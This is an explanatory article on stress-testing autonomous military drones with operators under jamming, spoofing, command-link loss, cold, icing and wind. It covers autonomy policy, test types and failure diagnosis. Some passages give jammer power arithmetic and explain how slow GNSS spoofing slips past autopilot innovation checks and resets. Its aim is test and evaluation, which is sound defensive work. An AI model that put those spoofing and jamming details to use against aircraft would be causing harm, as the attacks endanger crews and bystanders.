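# Testing autonomous military drones with their operators under jamming and extreme weather

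## What is a stress test with operators in the loop?

A stress test of a military drone deliberately pushes the aircraft towards failure so that its builders can find the weak points before an opponent does. For an autonomous drone, which carries out some functions without commands from a person, the usual sources of stress are radio interference and bad weather. "Operators in the loop" means that soldiers take part alongside the engineers who built the drone. Armies and manufacturers run these tests on closed ranges, where a crash means losing an airframe and some time. Much of the interest comes from the war in Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Each side tries to cut the other's drones off from their operators.

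### An imagined trial

Suppose an army is testing a small fixed-wing drone that must fly eight kilometres over open country, find a parked truck and circle it. On the first morning, a soldier launches the drone in light wind with no interference. It reaches the truck and returns, and the engineers save the flight log as a baseline. Without this baseline, if the drone missed the truck in a later test, they couldn't tell whether the cause was jamming or an unrelated fault, such as a badly calibrated compass.

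In the afternoon the range's electronic warfare team jams satellite navigation, and the soldier flies the same route again. Three kilometres out, the aircraft begins to drift left, but the map on her screen still shows it on course. She notices the drift only because the video shows a river where there should be fields. She takes manual control and brings the aircraft home.

That evening the engineers go through the log and find that the software kept using satellite positions for forty seconds after jamming made them unreliable. They tighten the rule for rejecting such positions, replay the recorded flight through the new software and load it onto the aircraft. The next morning the soldier flies the route twice, first without jamming, to check that the repair has broken nothing else, and then with it. This time the aircraft finds the truck. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office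 that brings in commercial technology, ran a real trial much like this one in Alaska in June 2025, Defense News reported.

In the imagined scenario, the aircraft lost its position and the soldier's screen didn't show this. Both count as failures under the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines failure as any loss of intended function. The causes it lists include jamming, spoofing, human error and "faulty human-machine interaction".

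### Who does what in an uncrewed aircraft system

The aircraft is one part of an uncrewed aircraft system. The aircraft carries motors, a battery, sensors, a payload such as a camera or a warhead, and a flight controller, the small computer that keeps it steady. An autonomous aircraft often has a second computer for navigation and image recognition. The ground equipment includes a launcher, if the aircraft needs one, and a ground station, which may be a laptop or a handheld controller with an antenna. The ground station sends the operator's commands, displays the video and the map, and usually holds the planned route. The command link connects the ground station to the aircraft, either by radio or through a thin optical fibre that the aircraft unspools behind it.

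The operator plans the route, judges whether the weather is fit for flying, interprets the video, chooses the target and decides when to abandon the mission. This often takes several people. According to CSIS, a single first-person-view strike drone (one that a pilot steers by its onboard camera) has a crew of three to six: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS also considers the command link the critical weakness of today's drones, because most of them fall or drift off course when it is cut.

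Autonomy is a way of moving some of these tasks from the operator to the aircraft, and drones differ in which tasks have moved.

| Task | Remote control | Autonomous navigation | Autonomous flight to a chosen target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the aircraft steady | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Working out where it is | Operator, from video and map | Aircraft | Aircraft, relative to the target in its camera image |
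| Steering along the route | Operator | Aircraft, between points the operator set | Either |
| Choosing the target | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Steering the final approach | Operator | Operator | Aircraft |
| What the flight depends on most | A working command link | A usable position | A clear view of the target |

One aircraft can pass through all of these modes in a single flight. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that loiters and then dives into its target, did this. The operator flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, and the drone could then pursue the selected target even after losing its data connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

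Testers do better to speak of autonomous tasks than of autonomous drones. In *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a handbook for US Air Force testers, Livermore and Leonard (2020) define autonomy as a set of capabilities that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. They apply the term to specific tasks over a limited time, never to a whole system. They call "fully autonomous" a misnomer, because every such system has to deal with a human at some point, and they consider arguments about "levels of autonomy" unhelpful to testing. That last view is a little strong, because official policy depends on categories, but the advice about tasks is sound. A tester can measure whether an aircraft holds its route for ten minutes without satellite navigation, but not whether it is "autonomous" in general.

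The policy categories depend on who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 definitions, a weapon that engages only targets or specific target groups chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous, as is everything in the table above. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. The distinction can become unclear in flight. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether searching for the individual tanks still counts as pursuing what the operator chose. It is therefore worth recording in a trial whether the aircraft reached the chosen target or only a similar one.

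CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. It judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that carries out every step from planning through the strike by itself, and that Russia's V2U is the closest.

### Navigation, jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation, or GNSS, works out a position from the timing of radio signals sent by several satellites; GPS is the American system. Inertial navigation starts from a known position and adds up measured accelerations and rotations. It needs no outside signal, so jamming does not affect it, but small measurement errors accumulate and the estimate gets worse during the flight. Visual navigation uses camera images of the ground, either comparing each image with the last to estimate movement or matching it to a stored map to estimate position. It needs enough light and recognisable features on the ground.

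Jamming overpowers a radio signal with stronger interference. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, for example to give it a wrong position. A heavily jammed satellite receiver stops producing positions, which the software can detect, but a spoofed one may keep producing positions that look correct.

"It flew under jamming" is an incomplete result unless it includes which signals were jammed, because a jammer may block the command link, satellite navigation or both. A remotely controlled drone may fly on with little trouble without satellite navigation, since its pilot can steer by the video, but be lost within seconds if the command link is blocked. A drone that navigates by itself from satellite positions may keep flying without the command link but be lost without satellite navigation.

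### Demonstration, developmental test, operational test, sandbox trial

Companies and armed forces use the word "test" for at least four activities, and they support very different conclusions.

A demonstration is meant to show that something can work once. On July 16, 2026, the American defence contractor L3Harris (2026) announced that it and Shield AI, a maker of autonomy software, had completed a first flight of their products together. Several uncrewed aircraft carried a payload that detects and characterises radio threats, and they shared their findings through an L3Harris system named DiSCO. Shield AI's Hivemind software, on board an L3Harris aircraft named Green Wolf, then routed the aircraft that followed through a safe zone "without human intervention". The flight was real progress from February, when the companies first tried the combination in simulation. In March, L3Harris (2026)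 had announced plans for live flights with actual radio emitters.

An outsider can learn little else from the announcement. L3Harris did not report the number of flights, any failures, the weather, the strength of the interference, or any role for soldiers in the flying. The software steered aircraft around a threat, which is useful but different from continuing to fly within a jammer's range. The account comes from the two companies selling the products, and the trade outlet Army Technology repeated it, relying on their word. L3Harris called the event both a "flight test" and a "flight demonstration", and Army Technology called it a "live flight trial".

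One reported success can be weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails half the time has a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If the maker reports the success but not the number of attempts, a reader cannot distinguish that system from one that nearly always works.

A developmental test helps engineers find and repair faults. They choose the conditions, often vary one thing at a time, and may use trained test pilots. A failure is useful if they can identify its cause from the log. The afternoon flight in the imagined trial was a test of this kind.

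An operational test checks whether typical users can do the real job with the system in realistic conditions. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026) describes how the US Army evaluated the Sgt Stout, a short-range air defence vehicle. In 2024, evaluators joined the planned exercises of units that already had the vehicle and watched soldiers operate and maintain it on unit missions against representative threats. Maintenance matters because a drone that flies well but takes an engineer to repair may be of little use to a platoon.

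A sandbox trial takes place on a closed range where failure is acceptable and the builders may change the system between flights. The US Air Force came close to this with "Game of Drones", a week of experiments on a dry lake bed at Edwards Air Force Base in December 2025. *Edwards launches “Game of Drones” to help deliver Drone Dominance* (Kohler, 2026) reports that six companies and a group of government engineers took part, under agreements that let firms design, 3D-print and test small drones there. Kohler mentions neither soldiers at the controls nor jamming. A trial that added both would be the kind imagined above, a stress test in a sandbox, with the repairs of a developmental test and some of the realism of an operational one. But a drone whose software changes between flights is not quite the same system each time, so adding up the week's successes can mislead.

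The US Army used to test in separate stages, with contractors going first, then government developmental testers, then operational testers. The final report often came too late to influence the design. Gaydon and Barrett, both senior officials of the Army's test command, now want evaluators to collect suitable data from every stage, including company tests and unit training, and to brief emerging results within seven days of an operational event. Livermore and Leonard had argued in 2020 for combining developmental and operational testing of autonomous systems and involving users as early as possible. There is a good case for speed, but once data from all these sources are combined in one evaluation, somebody has to record which flights had soldiers at the controls and which had the manufacturer's best pilot.

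### Three meanings of "warfighter in the loop"

"Warfighter" is the American military's word for the soldier who will use the equipment. A "warfighter in the loop" may be doing any of three jobs.

The soldier may control the aircraft, or at least decide whether it attacks. This is the usual meaning of "human in the loop", and it roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. Or the soldier may supervise, watching the aircraft carry out the mission and stepping in if something goes wrong, which people often call "on the loop". Marketing can differ from practice. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. By that account, the operator controls the attack, though the system might be able to act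 more independently.

*User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026), a study of ten defence software programmes, uses the remaining sense of "in the loop", in which soldiers' feedback reaches the designers often enough to change the product. A soldier could fill this role for a drone without controlling it. The US Army holds "soldier touchpoints" for this purpose. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, described one at Fort Hood in Texas where developers adjusted a prototype mortar over several days of repeated trials.

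US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often cite such a requirement. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows many different arrangements.

The differences matter most under jamming. A soldier who controls the aircraft by radio loses control when the link fails, and the trial then measures what the aircraft does by itself. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement, even after a system failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable. A supervisor may be unable to do this when the command link is jammed, though the failure is less visible than a pilot's loss of control, so a trial that never jams the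 link has not tested the supervision. If soldiers only give feedback, the flights may teach the engineers a lot about screens and batteries but provide no evidence of how well soldiers fly the drone. A trial report should therefore state, for every sortie, who had the controls, what that person could override, and whether the link was working when that person needed it.

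## How do jamming and spoofing make an autonomous aircraft fail?

Most military drones carry two receivers that radio interference can disrupt, one for navigation satellites and one for the operator's commands. The drone's software largely determines what happens after either signal is lost. Near the same jammer, one drone may fly on for ten minutes with a growing position error, while another with identical receivers lands immediately.

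### How much jamming reaches the aircraft

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. *IS GPS 200N*, the official specification for GPS signals, sets a minimum received power of −158.5 dBW for the main civilian signal. This equals −128.5 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten). The signal is weaker than thermal noise, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A receiver can detect it only because it has a copy of the code each satellite transmits.

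The jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, is the power of the jamming at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal. In decibels the division becomes a subtraction. Suppose a 1-watt source stands 10 kilometres from the aircraft with nothing in between, and transmits equally in all directions on the GPS frequency of 1575.42 MHz. One watt is 30 dBm. The transmission weakens as it spreads out, by

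loss in dB = 32.45 + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 20 log₁₀(distance in km)

which comes to 116.4 dB here. The jamming therefore arrives at 30 − 116.4 = −86.4 dBm, and

J/S = −86.4 − (−128.5) ≈ 42 dB.

The jamming is about 16,000 times as strong as the satellite signal. Doubling the distance takes off only 6 dB.

The code lets a receiver tolerate some jamming that is stronger than the signal, so the jamming-to-signal ratio alone doesn't determine whether the receiver fails. Receivers also report the carrier-to-noise density, a measure of signal quality in dB-Hz. Without jamming, the minimum GPS signal gives roughly 45 dB-Hz. If the 1-watt source spreads its power as noise over 2 MHz, the figure drops to about 21. Kriezis and colleagues treat 27 as the point of signal loss, so the receiver would probably stop producing positions. Safran, which sells navigation equipment, similarly puts the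 reach of a 1-watt jammer at 10 kilometres or more.

In practice, jamming often affects the aircraft less than this. A hill can block the jamming, so a drone may navigate well at 30 metres and lose its position when it climbs to 300. An antenna that receives best from above weakens interference from the ground, though less so when the aircraft banks. Larger drones can carry an array of antennas that reduces reception from the jammer's direction, but the array adds weight and expense. Receivers can also filter out interference in a narrow frequency band, or use satellites that transmit on other frequencies.

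For these reasons, a jammer's wattage is a poor measure of how severe a test is. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that a jammer of only 1 to 1.6 watts substantially degraded the accuracy of a receiver on a car roof at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where participants can legally test receivers against interference. The same jammer might affect a drone 200 metres up much more or much less, so testers need to measure the interference on the aircraft itself.

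### How quickly the position drifts

When satellite positions stop, the aircraft can continue on inertial navigation. The accelerometers always have some error. If the error is a constant b, it adds bt to the estimated speed after t seconds, and

position error = ½ b t².

VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?*, a sensor manufacturer's guide, lists a typical error of 1 milli-g, or 0.0098 m/s², for industrial-grade accelerometers. Uncorrected, that error puts the position off by about 18 metres after one minute and 440 metres after five. The guide lists an error ten times larger for consumer-grade sensors, which puts the position off by 4.4 kilometres after five minutes.

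Gyroscope errors can matter even more than accelerometer errors. A drifting gyroscope makes the software's estimate of which way is down slightly wrong, so part of gravity appears as sideways acceleration. USAF Test Pilot School's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* calls this indirect path the more dangerous one. VectorNav's industrial grade has a gyroscope error of 10 degrees per hour, and the resulting position error grows with the cube of time. It is about 17 metres after one minute, nearly the same as the accelerometer's contribution, and about 2.1 kilometres after five minutes.

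These figures assume that nothing corrects the sensors. In practice, the software estimates many of the sensors' errors while satellite navigation still works, so a drone jammed ten minutes into a flight should drift less than one jammed just after launch. A trial that always starts jamming at the same moment won't show this difference. Fixed-wing drones can also combine airspeed with compass heading to slow the growth of the position error, but a wrong wind estimate will still push them off course.

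Cheap drones have much weaker backups for GPS. INAV, an autopilot popular with hobbyists, can estimate a usable position from its inertial sensors for about 1.5 seconds after losing GPS, according to its manual, *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that most small commercial drones either rely on GPS alone or lack the sensors to navigate through a long outage.

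### Why spoofing can be worse than jamming

An autopilot combines its sensor readings in a navigation filter, usually a version of the Kalman filter. The filter predicts the aircraft's position from the accelerometers and gyroscopes. When a satellite position arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, the documentation of a widely used open-source autopilot, calls the difference the "innovation". The filter then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the innovation that depends on how uncertain the prediction and the satellite position are.

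Suppose the typical error is 3 metres for the prediction and 4 metres for the satellite position. The filter squares these errors to get 9 and 16, then moves its estimate 9/(9 + 16), or 36 percent, of the way from the prediction to the satellite position. If the two are 10 metres apart, the estimate moves 3.6 metres.

Heavy jamming increases the filter's calculated uncertainty, so the software can warn the operator, who can then take over or turn back. When the aircraft is spoofed, the filter keeps making corrections, and its calculated uncertainty stays small while the true error grows. USAF Test Pilot School's *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, a course reading for test pilots and engineers, describes such a filter as "confidently wrong". The operator may then see no reason to intervene.

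The usual defence is to reject any satellite position that lies too far from the prediction. With the errors above, the difference between the two, called the innovation, should typically be about 5 metres, the square root of 25. A Test Pilot School exercise uses the same figure for a false signal that starts to drift away at 3 metres per second. With a threshold of about 15 metres, detection takes five seconds, and a healthy signal triggers a false alarm about once in 330 measurements. Lowering the threshold to 10 metres cuts detection to 3.3 seconds but raises the false alarm rate to about once in 22 measurements.

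The exercise assumes that the prediction stays correct, which is optimistic. In a real filter, every false position that passes the check pulls the estimate slightly toward it, so the next false position looks more plausible. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) gives the conditions under which spoofed positions stay within a filter's statistical limits. Checking measurements individually is therefore a weak defense against slow spoofing.

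Slow spoofing can still be detected from the flight log. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated drones running ArduPilot while false signals shifted their positions by 2 to 20 centimetres per second. At the fastest rate, the error would reach 120 metres in ten minutes. An offline monitor that smoothed the innovations over time detected all 20 simulated attacks at each rate, with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms. These results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84 percent, and real sensors are messier than simulated ones. Even so, the check is easy to run on the evening after a flight, provided the aircraft saved its innovations.

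The Test Pilot School recommends tracking the time from the start of the false signal to its detection, and the misleading period, which is the total time the true error exceeds the limit the system reports as safe. In the course's final project, students check a navigation system over 30 spoofing events against limits of five seconds for detection and one second for the misleading period. The imagined drone of the previous section, which used bad positions for forty seconds, would fail this check by a wide margin.

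Spoofing is also difficult. Kriezis and colleagues explain that a receiver already following the real satellites will usually keep following them unless the false signals overpower the real ones or jamming breaks the connection first. In two of their seven spoofing tests in Norway, their example receiver never picked up the false signals. If spoofing doesn't affect a drone in a range test, the tester has to find out whether its software rejected the false positions or its receiver never produced any.

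### Switching too late or too early

Once the software detects a problem, it has to switch from satellite positions to a backup. If it switches too late, the backup starts from an estimate that bad positions have already corrupted. Switching too early, for example because a hard turn looked like a fault, makes the aircraft start to drift even though its satellite position was still good.

Autopilot settings make this trade-off explicit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot triggers its failsafe when two of three measures of disagreement, for position, velocity and compass, exceed a threshold for one second. By default, a multicopter flying autonomously then lands, which is sensible for a hobbyist in a park but means losing a military drone if it is over enemy positions. The manual suggests thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0. A threshold near the top of this range lets an aircraft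 with a bad position estimate fly further before it lands, while one near the bottom means an aggressive manoeuvre can force a landing when nothing is wrong.

Returning to satellite navigation is risky too. ArduPilot rejects satellite positions that differ too much from its prediction, but if the difference persists, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its estimate to the satellite position. This corrects the error if the inertial estimate has drifted and the satellite position is right, but if the signal is spoofed, the aircraft adopts the false position. The software would pass a five-second spoofing test because the test would end before the reset.

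*EKF3*, a user's post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a related failure. The aircraft flew steadily on visual navigation during a GPS outage. When GPS returned, the position it gave was wrong by around 300 metres, and the navigation filter appeared to jump to that position, which made the aircraft unstable. This is only one report, and the user had fed the visual positions into the filter as if they came from a GPS receiver, which may have contributed. But it suggests that a trial should continue for some minutes after the jammer is switched off.

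PX4, the other major open-source autopilot, now has an experimental mode for this situation. According to PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)*, the filter drops unreliable satellite data without resetting and uses it again only after it passes tests. The mode requires another source of position or velocity and good satellite reception at the start, and the aircraft may still jerk when satellite data returns. *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes that the filter continuously adjust the weight it gives satellite positions, based on how much recent ones differed from its predictions. This avoids an abrupt switch, but slow spoofing that keeps those differences small could presumably keep the weight high.

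### When jamming blocks the command link

The ratio of jamming to signal on the command link depends on where the aircraft is. Suppose the operator's transmitter and the jammer have equal power and similar antennas. When the aircraft is 6 kilometres from the operator and 2 kilometres from the jammer, the jamming arrives nine times as strong as the commands. A drone on its way to a target usually flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so the link gets worse as the drone nears the target, when the operator needs it most.

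Commands and video travel in opposite directions, so a jammer can block one without blocking the other. A jammer near the target is close to the aircraft's receiver but far from the operator's. The operator may therefore see clear video from an aircraft that no longer responds to commands. Radios can resist jamming by hopping between channels or spreading the signal over a wider band, as *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) describes. A jammer then needs more power to block the signal, but a powerful enough jammer can still do so.

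After a set time without contact, the autopilot takes the action its crew chose in advance. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the options, which include holding position, returning, landing and shutting down. An autonomous drone can also continue its mission. A short delay before the autopilot acts ends missions over brief interruptions, but a long one leaves the aircraft flying without supervision.

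Losing satellite navigation and the command link together is worse than either failure alone would suggest. An ordinary return home needs a position, so an aircraft with spoofed navigation may fly to the wrong place. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the autopilot takes the more severe action when several failsafes trigger together, so an aircraft set to return after one failure may land after two. ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* can bring a multicopter home, or part of the way, without a position estimate. Testers who only jam the two signals separately will not see how the aircraft behaves when it loses both.

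### What the aircraft can fall back on

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that no single alternative to satellite navigation suits every mission. It listed cameras, the stars, radio signals meant for other purposes and several kinds of map matching. Cameras are the most common choice for small drones.

Visual navigation that only compares one image with the next drifts, much as inertial navigation does, though usually more slowly. Matching images to a stored map removes the accumulated error. *AeroMap3D* (2026) matched camera images to satellite images, terrain heights and building outlines, with a mean error of 5.88 metres over 55 kilometres of flight, compared with 17.17 metres for an older style of map matching on the same data. Odometry without a map mostly failed. However, the method received motion estimates derived from a satellite navigation reference,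 so an aircraft that has to measure its own motion would probably do worse. The tests also covered only eight sites, all around Austin, Texas. The paper lists steep camera angles, unmapped structures and seasonal changes as causes of failure. Cloud or snow can also block the camera's view completely.

*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) reports real flights by the winning system in a challenge run by SPRIN-D, the German innovation agency. The drone compared the shape of the terrain and objects below it with a stored height map, so it would have much less to match over a flat field. In one flight, the team gave it a starting position that was 32 metres off, and it corrected the error after observing some trees.

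This is a big improvement on ten years ago. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) reviews a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had three teams fly drones to a red vehicle or barrel without GPS or a command link. In the last comparative experiment, in May 2017, the drones reached the goal in 49 of 303 runs and returned to the start in 23. One can't compare these success rates directly with the map-matching results, because the courses led through dense scrub and the inside of a building, and reaching a goal is a different task from finding a position. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026) makes a similar point about simulated flights, in which an aircraft can reconstruct the shape of its route accurately and still arrive at the wrong place because the whole route has shifted.

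A fibre-optic link protects a drone's commands and video from radio jamming by carrying them inside the fibre. But the aircraft has to carry a heavy spool, cannot go further than the fibre reaches, and loses its link for good if the fibre snags on a tree or breaks. The fibre also does not protect the satellite signals that a drone uses to navigate by itself.

Of the fallbacks, autonomous flight to a chosen target protects best against jamming but leaves the operator with the least control. It needs neither satellite navigation nor the radio link during the final approach, because the software steers to keep the target centred in the camera image. But another method must first bring the aircraft close enough for the operator to see the target. During the approach, smoke, a tree line or a sharp turn can break the track, and the software may follow a similar object nearby instead. If jamming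 has cut the link by then, nobody can correct the mistake.

### Telling interference from a software fault

In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its ground control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly looked into whether North Korean interference with GPS was responsible, according to Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*. Whether interference caused a crash should be easier to determine on a test range, where the tester controls the jammer, but doing so still requires the right data.

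Ukrainian units do a rough version of this analysis in the field. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a trainer gave the example of a pilot who loses control after ten minutes. His unit reviews the frequencies, altitude and route, and collects such cases to find patterns.

Receivers can help detect jamming and spoofing, but their warnings are not proof. PX4 can log the receiver's noise level, gain, and jamming and spoofing warnings. Kriezis and colleagues tested how well inexpensive receivers on the ground could detect interference and identify its type. Jamming raises the received power and lowers the signal quality, whereas a spoofed signal has higher quality than expected for the received power. Their method detected interference more than 99 percent of the time but was much worse at identifying the type. It identified spoofing correctly 53 to 67 percent of the time using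 geostationary satellites, and almost never using GPS satellites. Under some kinds of jamming, one receiver reported spoofing about half the time.

The tester also needs to know the aircraft's true position from a source that the jammer cannot affect. A GPS tracker on the aircraft will fail too. In the DARPA programme, three synchronised cameras around each target showed whether the drone had reached it. The clocks also need a time source that the jammer cannot affect, because spoofing can falsify time as well as position, and a log with the wrong time will not match the record of when the jammer was on.

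To use the table, the tester needs an independent record of the aircraft's track, the times the jammer was turned on and off, and data from a flight over the same route without interference.

| Failure | What the operator sees | What the test must log | What points to a fault in the aircraft instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jammed satellite navigation | Position warning; aircraft leaves its mission or lands | Signal quality for each satellite, received power, receiver gain | Signal quality falls but received power does not rise, as with a loose antenna cable |
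| Spoofed satellite navigation | Normal map that disagrees with the video | Raw satellite positions, innovations, signal quality against received power | Raw positions match the true track but the filter's estimate does not |
| Inertial drift | Smooth track on the map, slowly diverging from the video | Time since the last accepted satellite position, estimated sensor errors | Drift much faster than the sensors' specification allows, or present without jamming |
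| Late or premature switch | Sudden jump on the map, jerk or unexpected landing | Every accepted and rejected measurement, every reset, the source in use, software version and settings | The same switch occurs when engineers replay the flight with clean satellite data |
| Jammed command link | Frozen video, or clear video from an aircraft that ignores commands | Packets sent and received in each direction, radio power, channel, distance, altitude | Packets arrive intact but the autopilot does not act on them |
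| Lost visual position | Growing error over uniform ground or in poor light | Original images, number of matched features, map version | Engineers can match the saved images to the map by hand |
| Broken fibre | Video and control stop together | Optical signal level, length of fibre unspooled | Optical signal stays normal while the video stops |
| Lost or wrong target | Marker disappears or moves to another object | Original video, the operator's selection, tracker output, link status | Tracker makes the same mistake with a clear view and no jamming |

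## What do cold, ice, wind and heat add?

Jamming cuts an aircraft off from information. Bad weather can do this too, by hiding the ground from the camera, but it also reduces the available battery energy and propeller thrust. A drone on a winter range may therefore land early or crash even when all its signals are intact. If the jammer was on at the time, the engineers could easily blame the jamming.

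### Cold batteries

A battery loses some of its voltage to its own internal resistance whenever current flows. The loss equals the current times the resistance. In the cold, ions move more slowly through the electrolyte and into the electrodes, so the resistance rises. *Multi-Domain Physics-Based MDO of Multirotor UAVs* (2026), a design method for drones, multiplies the resistance at 25 °C by

e^(−0.013 (T − 25)),

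where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At −20 °C the factor is about 1.8.

Suppose a cell at 3.8 volts has a resistance of 10 milliohms when warm, and the motors draw 30 amperes. The voltage drops by 0.3 volts to 3.5. At −20 °C, the resistance is 18 milliohms, and the voltage drops by 0.54 volts to 3.26. If the crew has set the autopilot to land at 3.4 volts per cell, the cold drone will land even though its battery holds as much charge as the warm drone's. The real drop is somewhat larger, because the motors need a certain power to keep the drone flying and draw more current as the voltage falls.

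*Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control* (2026) reports this fault in a ground vehicle. Cool cells set off the low-voltage alarm during hard acceleration, although they were not close to empty, and the alarm stopped once the cells had warmed up. This evidence is only anecdotal because the builders recorded no currents or temperatures.

Measurements of how much a cold battery can deliver vary widely. *Jointly Managing Electrical and Thermal Energy in Solar- and Battery-powered Computer Systems* (2023) found that a lithium battery delivered 80 percent as much energy at 0 °C as when warm, and 50 percent near −20 °C. *A Balloon-Borne Very Long Baseline Interferometry Experiment in the Stratosphere* (2018) reported similar figures for another type of lithium cell, about 75 and 50 percent. But the capacity of the cell in *Study on low-temperature cycle failure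 mechanism of a ternary lithium ion battery* fell 57 percent, from 24.5 ampere-hours at 25 °C to 10.5 at −10 °C. The small cylindrical cells in *Ternary Dimension-Synergistic Conductive Architecture*, discharged at the same relative rate, kept more than 75 percent at −40 °C. Testers therefore can't estimate a drone's winter flight time from a general curve and have to measure it with the drone's own battery.

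Batteries also heat up quickly when the drone draws a lot of power, as Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021) note in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*. A battery that starts cold may be weakest at take-off, when the motors need the most current. Testers should record the battery's temperature at launch, because two otherwise identical flights can turn out differently if one battery was kept warm inside a soldier's jacket beforehand.

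### Ice on the propeller

Ice forms on an aircraft from liquid water, and droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0 °C until they hit the aircraft and freeze. Propellers collect ice faster than wings because their blades are narrower and move faster through the air. The ice changes the shape of the blade, which usually reduces thrust and increases drag.

In *UAV Icing*, Müller, Villeneuve and Hann (2026) measured how much thrust a propeller loses to ice. They tested a 53-centimetre propeller, suited to a fixed-wing drone of about 25 kilograms, in a refrigerated wind tunnel. With droplets typically 20 micrometres across, thrust fell by 25 to 28 percent within a minute. It fell by 100 percent with 40-micrometre droplets and by 120 percent with 60-micrometre droplets, so at the largest size the propeller produced drag instead of thrust.

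These percentages partly reflect how much thrust the propeller produced when clean. At 4,200 revolutions per minute it produced only about 15 newtons, so a modest loss in newtons was enough to eliminate it. At 4,400 revolutions per minute it started from 25 newtons and lost 80 percent in a minute. An operator who noticed the loss early could presumably recover some thrust by opening the throttle, but this would drain the battery faster.

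Of the three temperatures that Müller and colleagues tested, icing did the most damage at −5 °C and the least at −15 °C. Near freezing, water runs along the blade before it solidifies and builds up irregular shapes, whereas at lower temperatures it freezes where it lands. An army that tests only on the coldest, driest days could therefore miss the worst icing.

At −5 °C, ice broke off the blades after 25 to 35 seconds and thrust recovered for a while. When one blade loses its ice before the other, the propeller becomes unbalanced and shakes the aircraft. The team stopped some runs because the vibration was too strong for their instruments.

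A multirotor steers by varying the thrust of its rotors, so ice can make it lose control as well as height. Müller and Hann (2024), in *UAV Icing*, tested a 38-centimetre rotor, a size used on 3-to-5-kilogram drones. In airflow simulating level flight, lift dropped by about 20 percent and then held steady. In airflow simulating a climb, thrust kept falling, and the team had to stop one run after 80 seconds because the motor was drawing more current than its controller could safely supply. Climbing may therefore be a poor way to escape an icing cloud. However, the rotor filled 54 percent of the wind tunnel's width, and the nearby walls may partly explain why lift held steady in level flight.

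Müller and Hann conclude that ice may raise the power a rotor needs by more than 300 percent. The same cold leaves the battery less able to supply that power. Heated propellers help, and Müller and colleagues describe one that can prevent ice down to −15 °C, but the heating also uses energy.

### Wind and range

A headwind reduces a drone's ground speed by the speed of the wind. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second through the air and has a 25-minute battery covers 30 kilometres in still air (1,500 seconds × 20 metres per second). If cold cuts the flight to 10 minutes and a headwind of 12 metres per second reduces the ground speed to 8 metres per second, the drone covers 4.8 kilometres (600 seconds × 8 metres per second).

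| Flight time | Still air | Headwind of 12 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 minutes | 30 km | 12 km |
| 10 minutes | 12 km | 4.8 km |

The cold and the wind each cut the range by 60 percent, and together they cut it by 84 percent. In the imagined trial, the truck eight kilometres away would be within range on a cold day or a windy day, but not on a day that is both.

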